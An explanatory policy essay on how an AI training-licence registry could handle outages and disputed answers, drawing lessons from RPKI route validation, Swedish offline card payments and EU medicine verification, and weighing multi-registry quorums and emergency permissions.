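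If a server that distributes the statements fails, networks keep using their saved copies until these expire, which takes at least five days for the statements that APNIC manages (Harrison, *RPKI availability concerns*, 2025). The routes then become "not found", and networks accept them, including any that had been invalid. RPKI therefore has a grace period followed by soft-fail. APNIC's *Resilience in the RPKI* (2025) points out that even a region cut off from the outside world would keep its local routes working.

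*Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit this by preventing a network from downloading the statements, which switches off its protection once the saved copies expire. At least 47% of the public servers were vulnerable to one version of the attack. But if networks refused routes they couldn't check, the same attack could disconnect them from many more networks than the one the attacker wanted to hijack. The paper mainly recommended more robust servers.

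In December 2025, Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues could not fetch data from 10 of 100 servers (*A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, 2025). Most of the failures probably mattered little, since the five regional internet registries distribute about 91% of the authorisations.

RPKI is a weaker precedent for soft-fail than it appears. Networks accept missing data largely because many address holders have never signed anything. If the law required a licence for every large training run, the registry would have a record of each one from the start, so a missing record would be suspicious.

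Müller-Brus and colleagues also describe a problem with partial data. Two networks may each have a signed statement permitting them to announce the same addresses. If only one statement expires, the network that held it is classed as "invalid" instead of "not found". An AI registry could create the same problem by publishing suspensions and reinstatements in separate files. An operator that received only the suspension would stop a developer that the authority had already cleared. A single file with every licence's current status avoids this.

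### Payment cards set a limit

When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal normally contacts the bank for approval. Since July 1, 2026, most Swedish adults have been able to buy food, medicines and fuel by card even when that connection is down, according to *Offline card payments* (2026), a press release from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank.

The customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains that the terminal saves the transaction and sends it on when the connection returns. The shop then gets its money, and the bank charges the customer's account.

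Before the scheme began, the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) listed two unsettled questions: how to curb abuse, and who should bear the loss if a customer couldn't pay. The agreement in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) deals with both through limits. The bank that issued the card bears the risk for each purchase up to a limit of at least 2,000 kronor, equivalent to the €200 limit in several other countries. The chip also limits total offline spending, and the count resets when the bank next approves a purchase online. For new cards, this second limit must cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. Terminals must try the bank first, so that shops don't use the offline method for convenience.

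For AI licences, the equivalent would be an allowance of computation. A developer could perform, say, 10²⁴ operations before needing a fresh "valid" answer, which would reset the allowance. The 100,000-chip cluster would use it up in about seven hours, and a cluster ten times as large would use it up ten times as fast, so an allowance limits the risk more directly than a grace period does.

The chip keeps a running total from shop to shop, but a licence file can't. A developer that presented its licence to four operators could use the full allowance at each. To prevent that, the authority could name one operator in each licence or divide the allowance among several.

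The comparison is also limited because a bank knows the most it can lose on an offline purchase and can treat that loss as a business expense, whereas an authority can't know the most damage a dangerous model might do, even if it knows exactly how many operations the developer performed.

### Pharmacies check later

Under a regulation of the European Union (2022), packs of many medicines carry a unique code. Before supplying a pack to a patient, a pharmacist normally checks the code against a shared database and marks it as used, so that nobody can sell a fake pack with the same code.

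If a technical problem prevents the check, the pharmacist must record the code and check it as soon as the problem is solved. The regulation doesn't explicitly allow the pharmacist to supply the medicine in the meantime. According to European Commission guidance, whether the pharmacist may do so depends on national law when the check is only temporarily impossible. If the code is permanently unreadable, the Commission recommends not supplying the pack.

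The rules are much stricter when the database does answer. If a country's database doesn't contain the code, a central hub passes the query to the databases of the other countries where the manufacturer meant to sell the pack. If none of them can confirm the code, the system raises an alert and generally flags a potential fake. If a pharmacist's check suggests that a medicine may not be genuine, the pharmacist must not supply it and must inform the authorities immediately.

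An AI registry should make the same distinction between a missing answer and the answer "unknown". "Unknown" means the registry is working but has no record of the licence. The most likely explanations are a forged licence or a clerical error, so an operator should refuse the work without a grace period. The authority could publish each licence's status before handing the licence over, so that honest developers with new licences are not turned away.

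RPKI handles this less well. Mohapatra and colleagues tell programmers to mark a route as "not found" if the software never checked it, so someone reading the result later can't tell whether there was no signed statement or no check. An operator should log "the registry had no such licence" separately from "our software never checked", because they call for very different investigations.

Pharmacies also have a reason for leniency that AI developers mostly lack, because a patient may need the medicine today, whereas a developer can usually finish its training run a few days late. Delayed checks could still be useful for AI if the operator can act on a bad result. A pharmacist can't take back a pill that a patient has swallowed, but an operator could keep the weights trained during the unchecked hours on its own machines until the registry confirmed the licence, and lock them if the licence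 turned out to be suspended.

### The registry as a political lever

The organisations that run internet registries are subject to the law of the countries where they are based. *SoK* (2024), a review of RPKI's security, warns that local authorities could legally compel them to block resources. A state that hosted the world's AI licence registry could put similar pressure on it.

Under hard-fail, the host state could block a foreign developer without a formal suspension by having the registry stop answering queries about that developer and blaming a technical fault. Under soft-fail, the state would have to make the registry issue a signed suspension, which the developer could show to a court or to other governments. But soft-fail would also let the state protect a favoured developer by taking the registry offline just before other countries expected a suspension.

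A related problem arises in one design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, in which a chip proves roughly where it is by exchanging messages with a trusted "landmark" computer. Whoever controls the landmark could disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages. The paper suggests making the messages anonymous, so that the landmark can't pick out a target, and letting chips use landmarks controlled by several states.

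Both ideas would work for a licence registry. If every operator downloads the same full list, the host state can't withhold one developer's status without anyone noticing. It has to either publicly mark that developer as suspended or cut everyone off.

A false suspension is dangerous under either rule. On January 3, 2024, an intruder logged in to the registry account of the telecoms company Orange España with the password "ripeadmin", which was in a leak of stolen credentials. The intruder changed the company's RPKI settings so that many of its routes became invalid, and other networks rejected them. According to the network monitoring company Kentik (2025), this was the first time anyone had used these checks to cause an outage. RPKI's soft-fail rule gave no protection, because the networks had received a definite answer. An AI registry would need strong controls on who can enter a suspension,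 and a quick way to correct a false one.

### Mirrors and several registries

Mirrors keep the last list available if the registry's own servers fail, but they can't sign a new one. Harrison makes this point about a proposed mirror of APNIC's data, which would become useless after about five days because some of its certificates would expire. If an AI registry issued four-hour lists, its mirrors would help for at most four hours. The mirrors would protect the registry well against an attack on its public servers, but not against a host state that ordered it to stop signing.

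To cover that case, several states could each run a registry with its own signing key. Suppose there are three registries, each failing to answer 1.7% of the time, and an operator needs some number of them to confirm that a licence is valid.

| Confirmations needed | Chance of too few answers for a valid licence | States needed to stop a developer | States needed to protect a suspended one |
|---|---|---|---|
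| 1 of 3 | 0.0005% | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.09% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 5% | 1 | 3 |

Requiring confirmation from two of three registries looks like the best compromise. No single state can stop or protect a developer, and ordinary failures are about 20 times rarer than with one registry. If 1% of licences were suspended and suspended developers could always block the check, there would be a 92% chance that a licence without two confirmations had been suspended.

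The failure rates assume that the three registries fail independently, which is hard to arrange. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that Amazon's cloud service hosted the data for 26 of the 90 RPKI servers they could reach. Three registries in three countries might still use the same cloud company or the same faulty software. An operator could also be both a registry's customer and its host, and an outage there would then affect both the check and the work.

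Adding registries can also create problems. Harrison opposes adding another independent source of signed RPKI data, partly because each new source can publish signed data about any address and so adds another place where things can go wrong. Networks might also fail to notice that they weren't using the backup, since it would give the same results as the original until the original failed. Operators of an AI scheme could guard against this by regularly switching off one registry. The three states would also have to agree on who can suspend a licence. If each decided for itself, a developer suspended by one could keep working with confirmations from the other two.

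### Emergency permission

If an outage outlasts any reasonable grace period, an authority might permit individual runs to continue, signing each permission with a backup key that it keeps offline. An official would check the developer's status in the authority's own records, which might be intact even if the public registry was down. Each permission would cover one named run for a short time, perhaps 48 hours, at no more than its present size.

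The operator shouldn't be able to grant this permission itself, because it earns money from every extra hour. The exception could also become routine, as it did when DigiCert delayed its revocations in 2024. An AI authority would have fewer cases to consider, but each developer would have strong reasons to push for an exception.

When the registry recovered, operators would check every run they had continued without a current status, as pharmacists do with their recorded codes. An independent reviewer could compare the emergency permissions with the authority's records and publish how many went to suspended developers. The reviewer should look for developers that repeatedly lose contact with the registry shortly before a decision about their licence.
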